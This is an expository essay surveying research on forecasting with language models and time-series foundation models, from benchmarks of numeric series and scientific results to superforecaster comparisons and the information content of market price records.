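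Each system was tested on 13 datasets with two error measures, which gave 26 comparisons. At least one of the reduced versions beat the original in all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll. These counts exaggerate the difference, because each original was compared with the best of three alternatives, and many margins were tiny. But the language model clearly didn't improve the forecasts enough to justify the extra computation. On a weather dataset, Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train, while the reduced versions took about two.

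The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that researchers who remove the language model and also change the layers around it or the tuning are testing a different system, not the value of language pretraining. Tan and colleagues left the surrounding layers in place, but their reduced versions still differed from the originals in both architecture and pretraining.

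Another of their experiments kept the architecture of CALF, which uses GPT-2, but replaced GPT-2's pretrained weights with random ones before training on the series. In 16 comparisons, versions with pretrained weights gave the best result eight times, and versions with random weights did so the other eight. Once the network had trained on the series, its earlier training on text made no clear difference.

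Their results suggest that GPT-2 had learned a little from text that was useful for forecasting. When the researchers froze the language model and trained only the layers around it, the pretrained weights beat random ones in 14 of the 16 comparisons, by about 3 percent at most. Training GPT-2 itself on series seems to replace what it had learned from text.

These results don't contradict LLMTime, which has no trainable layers. A language model that reads digits in a prompt can use only what it learned in training, while Tan and colleagues' systems could learn to forecast from the data. GPT-2 is also very small by current standards.

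### Knowing what the numbers measure

None of these tests made much use of text models' main strength, which is relating numbers to what they measure. A column of unlabelled values could be temperatures, heart rates or counts of bus passengers. With a heading, a model can infer the likely range of the values and what they are likely to depend on.

In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much such names help. They gave five language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, tables from 20 datasets in fields such as engineering, chemistry and medicine. Each row contained several measurements, and the models had to predict one more. The rows weren't successive readings, so the task differs from continuing a weather log.

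With five example rows and no names, the typical R² was close to 0, about the same as always guessing the average. Adding the names raised it to 0.35. The three best conventional methods, which saw the same example rows but not the names, scored −0.08 as a group. With 100 examples, the names added only 0.04, and the language models and conventional methods were about equally accurate. With names but no examples, the R² was −0.34, worse than guessing the average.

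The gain depended on attaching the right name to the right column. With five examples, correct names raised R² by 0.34. When the researchers moved the names to the wrong columns, the gain fell to 0.05. Names from an unrelated field made predictions slightly worse. When the researchers kept the correct names but rescaled the numbers to implausible sizes, the gain was still 0.23. The models therefore used the names mainly to infer how the quantities relate to each other, and to a lesser extent how large they should be.

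The models might have memorised some of the datasets, but six appeared only after all five models had finished training. Three contained new laboratory results, and three came from June 2026 records of buses and shared bicycles. With five examples, the language models had a lower percentage error than the conventional methods on all six. With 100 examples, their R² ranged from 0.76 to 0.90, compared with 0.83 to 0.85 for the conventional methods. Bus and bicycle services had published similar data for years, so the models could have learned the usual patterns, but not these outcomes.

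This is the clearest evidence that training on text helps models forecast numbers. Each model had the same architecture and weights with and without the names, so the gain must come from what it had learned about the named quantities.

Ma and colleagues also tested what happens when the names and the examples conflict. They used textbook formulas in which two inputs play different roles. For instance, a beam's depth affects how far it bends much more than its width does. In the examples, depth and width were always equal, so it was impossible to infer from the numbers which mattered more. The models mostly followed the names, and swapping the names tended to reverse their predictions.

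The researchers then replaced some of the examples with ones in which width mattered more than depth. Four of the five models responded roughly as Bayes' rule would require. After k contradicting examples, the weight on the textbook relation was close to

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − kb))),

where a measures how strongly the names favour that relation and b how strongly each example counts against it. If a is 3 and b is 1, the weight starts at 0.95, falls to 0.5 after three examples and reaches 0.12 after five. The fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave the names very little weight when the examples disagreed with them.

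Relying on names makes predictions worse when the world differs from the textbook. Of the five models, Gemini 3 Flash relied on names the most. In a task about soil strength, the models as a group kept following the names even when all five examples contradicted them.

The study also bears on Christiano's question of whether models forecast better directly or by reasoning step by step. The models normally answered immediately, and letting them first write up to about 2,000 tokens of reasoning did not substantially improve their forecasts. This is only weak evidence against the value of reasoning, since current models often reason at much greater length.

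### Models trained on time series

Developers have also trained large models on time series from scratch. These time-series foundation models learn from many thousands of series and can forecast new ones without further training. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, describe two main designs. The original Chronos sorts values into numbered bins and treats each bin as a token, so that a standard language-model architecture can predict the next token. TimesFM and Moirai instead group consecutive values into patches and turn each patch into a vector.

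GIFT-Eval is a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks. It scores the whole range of values that a model considers likely and compares the result with a simple rule that repeats the last season. The rule scores 1, and lower is better. Chen and Wang give these scores from July 2026:

| Forecaster | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last season | Simple rule | 1.000 |
| Auto-ARIMA | Statistical method | 0.912 |
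| DLinear | Linear model trained for each task | 0.846 |
| N-BEATS | Neural network trained for each task | 0.816 |
| Moirai-2.0 | Time-series foundation model | 0.516 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Time-series foundation model | 0.490 |
| Chronos-2 | Time-series foundation model | 0.485 |

The foundation models perform far better than the neural network and the linear model, even though those two were trained for each task. The foundation models' developers report that no test data leaked into training, but nobody has independently audited this.

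The table includes no text models. Park and colleagues' results suggest that older ones would do poorly, since GPT-4o did worse than a version of DLinear fitted only to the numbers in the prompt. That comparison used other datasets and a model from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how the best text models of late 2026 would score. For series of bare numbers, the case for using models trained on time series is much better documented than the case for using text models.

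Chronos also shows that the architecture and loss of a language model can work well for numbers without any text. Zhang and Gilpin think the loss may be an advantage. Chronos minimises log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities. Some other models minimise squared error, which favours forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Those models' forecasts of chaotic systems tended to flatten out, while Chronos kept producing realistic swings.

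Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting*, point out that the term "zero-shot" covers text models given a row of digits, models trained on other time series, and systems that look up similar series when they forecast. None of the three is trained on the target series, but they draw on different information. Kong and colleagues want benchmarks to report them separately and to test what happens when a system loses one of its sources of information.

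### Combining numbers and text

A time-series model that predicts electricity output very well from past values may still miss a shutdown that the operator has announced for Tuesday, but a language model can read the announcement. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of model without training either further.

In their system, the time-series model proposes several continuations of the series for the next few steps. The language model ranks these by how well they fit the text, or abstains if the text isn't relevant. The time-series model then completes the forecast, and the language model scores the result from 0 to 9 but never writes a forecast value itself. The system repeats this many times, exploring the branches that have scored well more often.

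Nguyen and colleagues tested four language models as a way to choose among forecasts from the time-series models Chronos and TimesFM. One of their benchmarks consists of 71 tasks in which the text contains information that the numbers don't. The combined system consistently did better than the time-series model alone. Since the time-series model was unchanged, the improvement came from the language model's choice of forecasts.

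The language model can choose only among the forecasts that the time-series model generates. If output has never fallen to zero, perhaps none of those forecasts will include a shutdown, and the language model can't add one.

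## Predicting experiments and news events before they happen

Many records describe something that happens only once, so a forecaster has no series to continue. Results sections and news stories, two of Yudkowsky's examples, mostly describe such events. A model may have been trained on thousands of papers about memory in mice and still have to work out what a new drug did to one group of mice. Researchers test this ability with outcomes from after a model's knowledge cutoff, which removes most look-ahead bias.

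Yudkowsky's argument compares a model with the writer of the text, but the main tests compare models with outside experts or skilled forecasters. Outside experts may be easier to beat than the team that ran an experiment, because the team usually knows more about it. Beating skilled forecasters at predicting news is harder than the argument requires, because most reporters are not skilled forecasters.

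### Choosing the real abstract

BrainBench, published in 2024, was an early test of this kind. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues prepared 200 test cases from recent abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Neuroscientists on the team wrote a second version of each abstract, with a substantially different result that still fitted the rest of the text. The test-taker had to pick the original.

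Fifteen language models averaged 81.4 percent accuracy, compared with 63.4 percent for 171 neuroscience experts. Counting only answers from people who rated their expertise on the item most highly raised the human figure to 66.2 percent. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. Training one of these, Mistral 7B, on another 1.3 billion tokens from neuroscience journals improved its score.

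Luo and colleagues counted the abstract with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, instead of having the model answer a question in words. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average log loss per token in bits, so the test is very close to what the models do in pretraining. Plain predictors beat the chat versions made from them by an estimated 2 to 4 percentage points.

Perplexity depends on every word, so a clumsily altered sentence could reveal the answer regardless of the science. To check this, the researchers showed the models only the sentences that differed between the two versions, and accuracy fell sharply. It also fell when they mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield. The models must therefore have used the rest of the abstract, including the methods. The models showed no sign of having memorised the abstracts, and did no better on articles from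 early 2023 than on later ones.

These checks leave one weakness, which is that scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and this can affect how they introduce the study. They might open with doubts about earlier claims for a drug if it failed to improve memory, or with the need for a treatment if it worked. A model that uses such hints is partly predicting how scientists write. The human experts saw the same hints, so hindsight alone doesn't explain why the models outperformed them, but the models may have been better at using them. The items that were difficult for models did differ from those that were difficult for people, with a correlation in difficulty of only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another.

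Publication bias could also help the models, since every abstract reports a result that a journal chose to publish. A cleaner test would use plans that scientists registered before their experiments and include the results they never published.

### Stating the result without seeing it

A harder test describes the experiment to the model without using the original abstract. For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), experts read physics, chemistry and biology papers that came out after March 2025, described each experiment's set-up and measurements in their own words, and wrote a question about the outcome. Of the 405 questions, 40 percent were multiple choice, 32 percent asked for a free-form answer, and 28 percent asked for a number that had to fall within an accepted range.

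Fifteen models, working without web search, answered between 14 and 26 percent of the questions correctly. A separate group of experts, each working in their own subfield, scored about 20 percent. The multiple-choice questions had three or four options, so someone who guessed on those and got everything else wrong would score roughly 10 to 13 percent. The weakest models were barely better than guessing, and the best were somewhat better than the experts.

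BrainBench's much higher scores don't contradict this, because recognising a plausible result is easier than stating one. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from the multiple-choice questions, accuracy dropped in nearly every model family. Numerical predictions were usually the least accurate. A model predicting a results section also gets no options, and often has to predict numbers.

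Giving the models relevant facts that experts chose from earlier papers raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. Part of this gain came from facts the models had already learned. When the models wrote their own background notes instead, they usually did worse than with no notes. They had much of the relevant knowledge but often failed to identify which facts mattered for the experiment.

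Models and experts both rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The largest difference between them was in how well these ratings matched their accuracy. Experts' accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80 percent on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy was about 20 percent at every rating.

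Suppose a fifth of the questions are predictable, and a forecaster answers 80 percent of those correctly and 5 percent of the rest. The overall accuracy is 20 percent. If the forecaster gives every answer a 20 percent chance of being right, the log loss of those probabilities is 0.72 bits per question. If a forecaster with the same answers can tell the two kinds of question apart, and so gives chances of 80 percent and 5 percent, the loss is 0.37 bits.

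The models' accuracy did rise with the human experts' ratings, so some outcomes were easier for the models too, but the models' own ratings didn't reflect this. In BrainBench, by contrast, a model was more likely to be right when the gap in perplexity between the two abstracts was large. This may be because BrainBench took confidence from the model's probabilities, while SciPredict asked the model to state it, though the two tests also differ in many other ways.

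### Experiments on people

Forecasts of social-science experiments have been much more accurate. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to forecast 476 effects from 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The model simulated how people would respond to each version of a survey, and they used the differences between the simulated groups as forecasts. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. For unpublished studies, which couldn't have been in the model's training text, the correlation was 0.90, so memorization is unlikely to explain the accuracy.

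In these experiments, people's reactions are the source process, so imitating people models the process itself. The training text contains a vast number of examples of people reacting to arguments and news, but far less about how a particular crystal forms or what a new compound does to a mouse. A high correlation also doesn't require accurate numbers, since a model that predicted every effect to be twice its true size would have a correlation of 1.

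### Whether and when an advance will happen

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into forecasting questions. GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from four options 79.2 percent of the time for advances after its knowledge cutoff. When it had to propose an approach itself, its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for matching what the scientists had done.

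GPT-5.4 did about as well as a coin toss at predicting whether an advance would happen by a given date, with 49.1 percent of its answers correct. Always answering "no" would have scored 57 percent. The models also tended to predict dates that were too late, by 9.5 months on average for GPT-5.4.

These last two results are weaker evidence about scientific knowledge than they seem. One question asked whether, by December 2025, researchers would show that a type of drug strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening heart and breathing side effects. GPT-5.4 answered "no" because such a narrow finding was unlikely to appear by then. That was sensible, since most findings that someone could describe in such detail never appear. But Wu and colleagues started from findings that did appear, and altered some of them to create questions with the answer "no". To do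 well, a forecaster would have to know how they chose the questions.

Selection also makes forecasts of dates look too late. Suppose several advances are each equally likely to come in any month from January 2025 to December 2027. A good forecast for each is the middle of that period, around the end of June 2026. But if the test includes only the advances that happened by March 2026, their average date will be in August 2025, and the good forecasts will look more than ten months too late on average.

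Wu and colleagues also compared advances from before and after each model's cutoff. GPT-5.4 chose the right approach only about 4 percentage points less often for the later advances, and its yes-or-no accuracy was about 1 point lower. The model evidently recalled few of the earlier findings, even though its training data could have included them. This fits the evidence that models mostly store what many texts repeat.

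### Training on which idea won

None of these models had trained specifically on the outcomes of experiments like those in the tests. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, tried such training with machine-learning research. They collected published scores on language-task benchmarks and made 11,488 pairs of competing methods. Given a benchmark and descriptions of two methods, a model had to pick the one that had scored higher.

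The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the better method both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25 percent. A rule that selected the same method in both orders for a reason unrelated to its quality, such as coming first alphabetically, would score about 50 percent.

Qwen3-8B scored 20.1 percent before training and 77.1 percent after training on about 10,000 recorded outcomes. The much larger GPT-5 scored 61.1 percent without such training. Qwen3-8B's training was a small version of training on records. It minimised the log loss on the name of the winner, with no explanation of why it had won, so the model improved from the outcomes alone.

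It is less clear how much of this applies to new research. No method appeared in both the training and the test pairs, but both sets came from the same benchmarks and years. On benchmarks from other fields, such as speech synthesis, with papers from 2024 onwards, the trained model scored 45.7 percent and GPT-5 scored 46.0 percent. On a separate set of pairs built by another research group, the trained model scored 63.4 percent, compared with 51.4 percent for a GPT-4.1 system that could look up relevant papers. Some of what the model learned carried over, but much of its advantage was specific to the benchmarks it had trained on.

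### News events and expert forecasters

For news events, the usual standard of comparison is the superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record. ForecastBench compares superforecasters with AI systems on questions about the future. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

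Language models are quickly catching up with superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better. Models had already overtaken the general public. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put the remaining gap at 0.017, about a year of progress, and projected that it would close in November 2026.

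The gap between language models and superforecasters may have closed sooner. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Like the other leading entries, it is a system built around language models rather than a language model working alone.

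Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024. ForecastBench has to adjust for differences in question difficulty to compare those forecasts with the forecasts of newer systems. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that this comparison grows less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

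The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by having professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. Example questions in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* include how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public by a certain date. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means the professionals did better.

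| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 is far too small to be statistically significant, but four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. Much of the bot team's performance also came from how its members were selected, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

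Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition.

Earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters are less reliable. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that scored 0.108 to the superforecasters' 0.111, but the outcomes of the questions were already known, and about 1.65 percent of the system's search results leaked later information. Its test on real future events covered only 64 questions, too few to show whether the system differed from the market.

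### Forecasts that start from a market price

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, where the current price or crowd forecast gives a probability for the event. The Forecasting Research Institute considers these questions a better test of human-like judgement than the ones it generates from economic and other data, because they often concern novel events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on the questions from markets and similar platforms.

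But forecasters can see an earlier market price when they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entries with that price. After correction for multiple comparisons, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to significantly beating it. On the 57 resolved market questions from their round, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market.

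ForecastBench also ran its own simpler models on the same market questions with and without the price. Dominus reports the results on an index where always forecasting 50 percent scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Nearly all the models' apparent skill on these questions came from the people and programs that had set the price.

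The result shows why a good score in a forecasting tournament may not come from the model's own understanding of the event. It doesn't show how well Cassi's system would do without prices, because these simpler models lacked the search tools of the leading systems.

### What forecasting models represent but don't state

Experiments on a model's activations can show whether the model has relevant information that its forecast leaves out. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B further trained for forecasting. Each prompt contained a question about a future event and several news articles. The model wrote out its reasoning, gave a short answer, and stated how likely the answer was to be right.

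The model was overconfident. It was right about 37 percent of the time, but its stated confidence averaged about 50 percent. When its stated confidence was 93 percent, it was right 70 percent of the time. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to predict whether an answer would be right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.4 percentage points for the probe and 9.3 for the model's own estimates.

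The evidence is fairly weak that this model had information it didn't state, as the title suggests it did. The probe and the model's own statements each gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one about 76 percent of the time, so the probe was no better at telling good forecasts from bad ones. It mainly corrected the model's overconfidence, which a simple adjustment to the stated numbers might also do.

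GLM-4.5-Air, which had no special training in forecasting, provides better evidence. A probe ranked its right answers above its wrong ones 78 percent of the time, and its stated confidence did so 69 percent of the time. The probe's advantage remained after the researchers removed cases where the reasoning had already given a probability. This model's activations did contain information about its accuracy that was missing from its statements. That supports one possible reading of SciPredict, that models can partly distinguish predictable outcomes from unpredictable ones but state their confidence badly.

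Sarfati and colleagues also removed one article at a time from Eternis-Forecaster's prompts. In 460 cases, this moved the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these, or 23 percent, the written reasoning changed no more than it normally does when the model answers the same prompt again, so a reader couldn't have seen from it how the article affected the forecast. When the researchers added a false article instead, the model accepted and cited it in 81 percent of questions, and followed it without mentioning it in only 2.5 percent.

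### Direct answers and written reasoning

Christiano asked whether a model forecasts better directly or by writing out a person's reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues came close to testing this with a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B. They compared its usual forecasts with the answers it gave when they made it skip the reasoning.

For 67 percent of questions, the immediate answer matched the one the model most often gave after reasoning. The stated confidence was also nearly the same. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on questions like those in training, and by less on questions from other news sources. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4 percent of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72 percent of the time.

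Mule and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices to train several versions of Qwen3-8B to write reasoning before choosing the better method. The table compares these versions with the one trained only to name the better method.

| What the model writes before its choice | Original benchmarks | Other fields | Separate set of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
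| Coherent reasoning | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% |
| Short, often superficial reasons | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| Nothing useful, or repeated sentences | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% |

Direct answers were best on the original benchmarks, but some of the versions trained to reason did better elsewhere. The version that did best elsewhere often wrote little more than that one method was newer, even when the descriptions gave no dates, so its advantage probably came from reinforcement learning and not from the reasoning itself. Thinking for longer helped GPT-5 modestly, raising its accuracy on the original benchmarks from 57.7 percent at the lowest setting to 61.1 percent at the highest.

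A model can gain much more by searching for better articles than by reasoning longer about the same ones. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right 86 to 94 percent of the time when the articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and only 26 to 33 percent when they didn't. Well-reported events are also easier to forecast, which explains some of the difference.

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports this distinction. The researchers gave models a fixed collection of older data and asked them to forecast later outcomes, such as which papers would receive the most citations. Letting models explore the data with tools greatly improved their results on tasks that required finding and combining evidence, but the gains were smaller or inconsistent on more structured predictions. Allowing more steps generally helped, because each step could bring in information the model hadn't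 yet used.

These results are evidence against the idea that models owe most of their forecasting skill to the reasoning they write down, but they don't show that the skill is independent of human reasoning. Eternis-Forecaster wrote out its reasoning during training, and may have learned to reach the same conclusions without writing the steps. Its pretraining text also contained many people's analyses of elections, wars and companies. The model that learned only the names of winning methods is a clearer case of learning from outcomes, but it too started from a network pretrained on a great deal of human argument.

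Researchers have tested pretraining alone much less. BrainBench measured plain predictors, while the other results come from assistants, models trained further to forecast, or systems with search tools. To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers could run Christiano's comparison on a plain predictor, using events after its knowledge cutoff.

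## What can be learned from records of market prices

Language models forecast news events better when they are given a market price, because the price combines other people's forecasts. Records of the prices themselves are much harder to predict. Unlike a pattern in a weather log, a pattern in a share price tends to disappear once traders find it, because they buy or sell to profit from it and their trades remove it.

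### Why price changes are hard to predict

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the standard argument in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965). It is easiest to follow for a futures contract, an agreement to buy something later at a price set now. Suppose traders in June are setting a price for wheat delivered in September. The wheat will be worth 220 dollars a tonne if the harvest is bad and 180 if it is good. If the two are equally likely, the contract price is 200 dollars.

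Tomorrow's weather forecast will either raise the chance of a bad harvest to 75 percent or lower it to 25 percent, so the contract price will be 210 or 190 dollars. The two outcomes must be equally likely, because today's chance of a bad harvest is 50 percent. The price is certain to move, but its expected change is zero.

The general proof is just as short. Write F for the contract price, S for the price of wheat in September, and Φ for what traders know. If Fₜ = E[S | Φₜ], then

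E[Fₜ₊₁ | Φₜ] = E[E[S | Φₜ₊₁] | Φₜ] = E[S | Φₜ] = Fₜ.

Traders can't expect tomorrow's information to move their estimate in a particular direction, because if they did, they would change the estimate today. A series of such estimates is called a martingale. The price of wheat itself can still change predictably. If everyone expects wheat to get cheaper after the harvest, then in June the September contract already costs less than wheat for immediate delivery.

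Samuelson extends the result to prices that rise at a constant average rate, which suits shares better. The theorem shows that price changes are uncorrelated with earlier changes, but they can still depend on them. For example, a large change might make another large change, up or down, more likely.

Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, calls a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. Testing this definition requires an assumption about how much return investors demand for taking risks. Efficiency then means that no trading system based on the information has an expected return above what investors demand for its risk. If a test finds predictable returns, the market may be inefficient, or the assumption about risk may be wrong.

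Fama distinguishes three versions of the hypothesis by the information they cover. The weak form covers past prices, the semi-strong form covers all public information, such as earnings announcements, and the strong form covers everything anyone knows. In 1970 Fama found no important evidence against the first two and limited evidence against the third, but also called efficiency an extreme hypothesis that we shouldn't expect to be literally true.

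The hypothesis limits only the average return that traders can expect. The older random walk model also assumes that the whole distribution of returns is the same every day, whatever happened before. This difference matters for a language model because its log loss depends on the whole distribution. Even in a random walk, past returns would help a model learn how large price changes usually are, although, as Fama points out, their order would not help.

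### Why some predictability remains

Grossman and Stiglitz conclude in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that a market can't be perfectly efficient when information is costly. If a share price already reflected everything that expensive research into the company would find, nobody would pay for the research. But if nobody did the research, the price couldn't reflect its findings, and somebody could profit by doing it.

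"On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets" (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models a market in which the return on a risky asset is θ + ε. A trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who don't pay see only the price. A high price may mean that the informed traders have found good news, or that the supply of the asset is low. The other traders can't observe the supply, so the price reveals θ only partly. They have to infer a hidden state from the price, as a language model does from the earlier entries in a weather log.

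Traders pay for information until the benefit no longer exceeds the cost. When information gets cheaper, prices therefore become more informative, and their future changes become harder to predict. Language models should have this effect if they make research into companies cheaper.

Market efficiency therefore limits only the return a forecaster can expect from information that prices already reflect, after subtracting trading costs and a fair reward for risk. A pattern worth 0.1 percent per trade can persist indefinitely if each trade costs 0.2 percent. Returns may also be predictably higher after a crash, if frightened investors demand a higher return for holding shares. Sims argues in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices* that prices should behave like a martingale over short intervals, but that this doesn't justify assuming the same in long-term projections.

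The limit on returns also depends on what traders know and how well they reason. A forecaster who draws better conclusions from the same company reports can beat the market. If the forecaster trades on those conclusions, prices move to reflect them. The pattern the forecaster used then fades from later records but remains in older ones, where a model can still learn it. The limit on returns therefore differs from the entropy floor of a price record, which depends on the best possible predictor and on everything in the record.

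### Price records in bits

The gain from a forecast can be converted into log loss. If returns follow a bell curve and a forecast explains a share R² of their variance, it lowers the loss by

−½ log₂(1 − R²)

bits per return. An R² of 0.4 percent saves 0.003 bits. Over a year of 252 trading days, this adds up to 0.7 bits, less than the information in a single coin toss. A forecast that gets the direction right 51 percent of the time saves only 0.0003 bits a day. In the earlier weather log, learning the seasons saved 1.7 bits on every temperature.

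A model can gain far more by predicting volatility, the standard deviation of returns. Large price changes tend to cluster, so recent returns contain a lot of information about how far the price will move next. Suppose daily volatility is 0.5 percent in calm periods and 2 percent in turbulent ones, and the two are equally common. The best single bell curve for all days has a standard deviation of about 1.46 percent. A model that correctly identifies each day as calm or turbulent can use the matching curve instead, which saves an average of 0.54 bits per return. This is almost 190 times the gain from an R² of 0.4 percent.

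A model can get about a third of the 0.54 bits without forecasting, by using a fixed curve with a sharper peak and fatter tails. To get the rest, it has to infer whether the market is in a calm or a turbulent regime, just as it had to infer whether the weather was in a wet or a dry one. If both regimes are equally likely beforehand, a day with no price change makes the calm regime four times as likely as the turbulent one, while a move of 2 percent makes the turbulent regime about 450 times as likely as the calm one.

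Competition between traders doesn't remove this pattern from share prices, because someone who knows that a share's price will move a lot tomorrow still doesn't know whether to buy or sell it. The forecast is useful for trading options, whose value depends on volatility, so we expect option prices to reflect it.

A model can remove much of its log loss on a price without forecasting returns. Suppose a share closed at 100 dollars yesterday and has a daily volatility of 1 percent. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all prices below 1,000 dollars has a loss of 16.6 bits on today's close, to the nearest cent. A model that uses yesterday's close and the volatility has a loss of 8.7 bits. If the exchange allows prices only in steps of 5 cents, learning this reduces the loss by another 2.3 bits. In a newspaper's price table, the prices of shares listed earlier also help predict those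 listed later.

| What the model knows | Saving in bits |
|---|---|
| Yesterday's close | 7.9 |
| Prices move in steps of 5 cents | 2.3 |
| Whether the day is calm or turbulent | 0.54 |
| The same day's return on another share, with a correlation of 0.6 | 0.32 |
| A return forecast with an R² of 0.4 percent | 0.003 |
| A forecast of direction that is right 51 percent of the time | 0.0003 |

The first four savings depend on the numbers in these examples, but no plausible change to those numbers would bring them close to the last two. Training on price records strongly rewards a model for learning the size of price steps, volatility and how shares move together, but only very weakly for learning whether a price will rise or fall.

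These figures are for returns that follow a bell curve, but real returns have fatter tails. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, warn that the formula can therefore understate how much a forecast could reduce squared error. They also expect the past to be more informative in volatile periods than in calm ones.

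The information in a forecast also limits how fast a trader's wealth can grow. For a single forecast, this limit is small. An R² of 0.4 percent allows about 0.2 percent of extra growth. But a trader who could repeat this every day, with free trading and unlimited borrowing, would gain up to 66 percent a year. So a regularity that barely affects a language model's training can be very profitable for an investor.

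Grossman and Stiglitz's model gives an idea of how much of this information should remain. In their main example, when traders gain nothing by switching between paying for the information and not paying, the variance of the return for someone who knows only the price is e^(2*ac*) times the variance for someone who also knows θ. Here *a* measures how strongly traders dislike risk, and *c* is the cost of the information. The informed traders' advantage in predicting the return is half the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, or 1.44*ac* bits. If *a* is 0.00001 per dollar and *c* is 200 dollars, the advantage is 0.003 bits.

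### Models trained on returns

Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested how well large time-series models predict the next day's return on American shares. Their revised version of November 2026 covers 2001 to 2023. They tested Chronos and TimesFM as released, the same models after further training on financial data, and models of the same designs trained from scratch on returns. For each test year, they trained the last two kinds of model only on financial data from earlier years.

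For comparison, the researchers trained several conventional methods, including CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. They measured R² against a forecast of zero for every return, so a model with a negative R² did worse than that forecast. They also simulated a strategy that each day bought the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price.

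The table shows results for models that saw the previous 512 trading days. The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by its standard deviation, on an annual scale, and a ratio above 1 is usually considered good. The last two columns leave out trading costs.

| Model | R² | Right direction | Annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.03% | 51.16% | 47.0% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, as released | −1.37% | 51.01% | 20.2% | 2.92 |
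| Chronos, further trained on returns | −1.89% | 50.27% | −0.9% | −0.32 |
| Chronos, trained from scratch on returns | −0.59% | 51.36% | 36.8% | 5.42 |

A strategy can make money from forecasts with a negative R² because it uses only their ranking, while R² also penalises errors in their size. Toto, another time-series model, had an R² of −111 percent and a Sharpe ratio of 6.10. Its forecasts were useless as numerical estimates but ranked the shares in a profitable order. The strategy also held about 300 shares on each side, which cancelled out much of the good and bad luck of individual companies.

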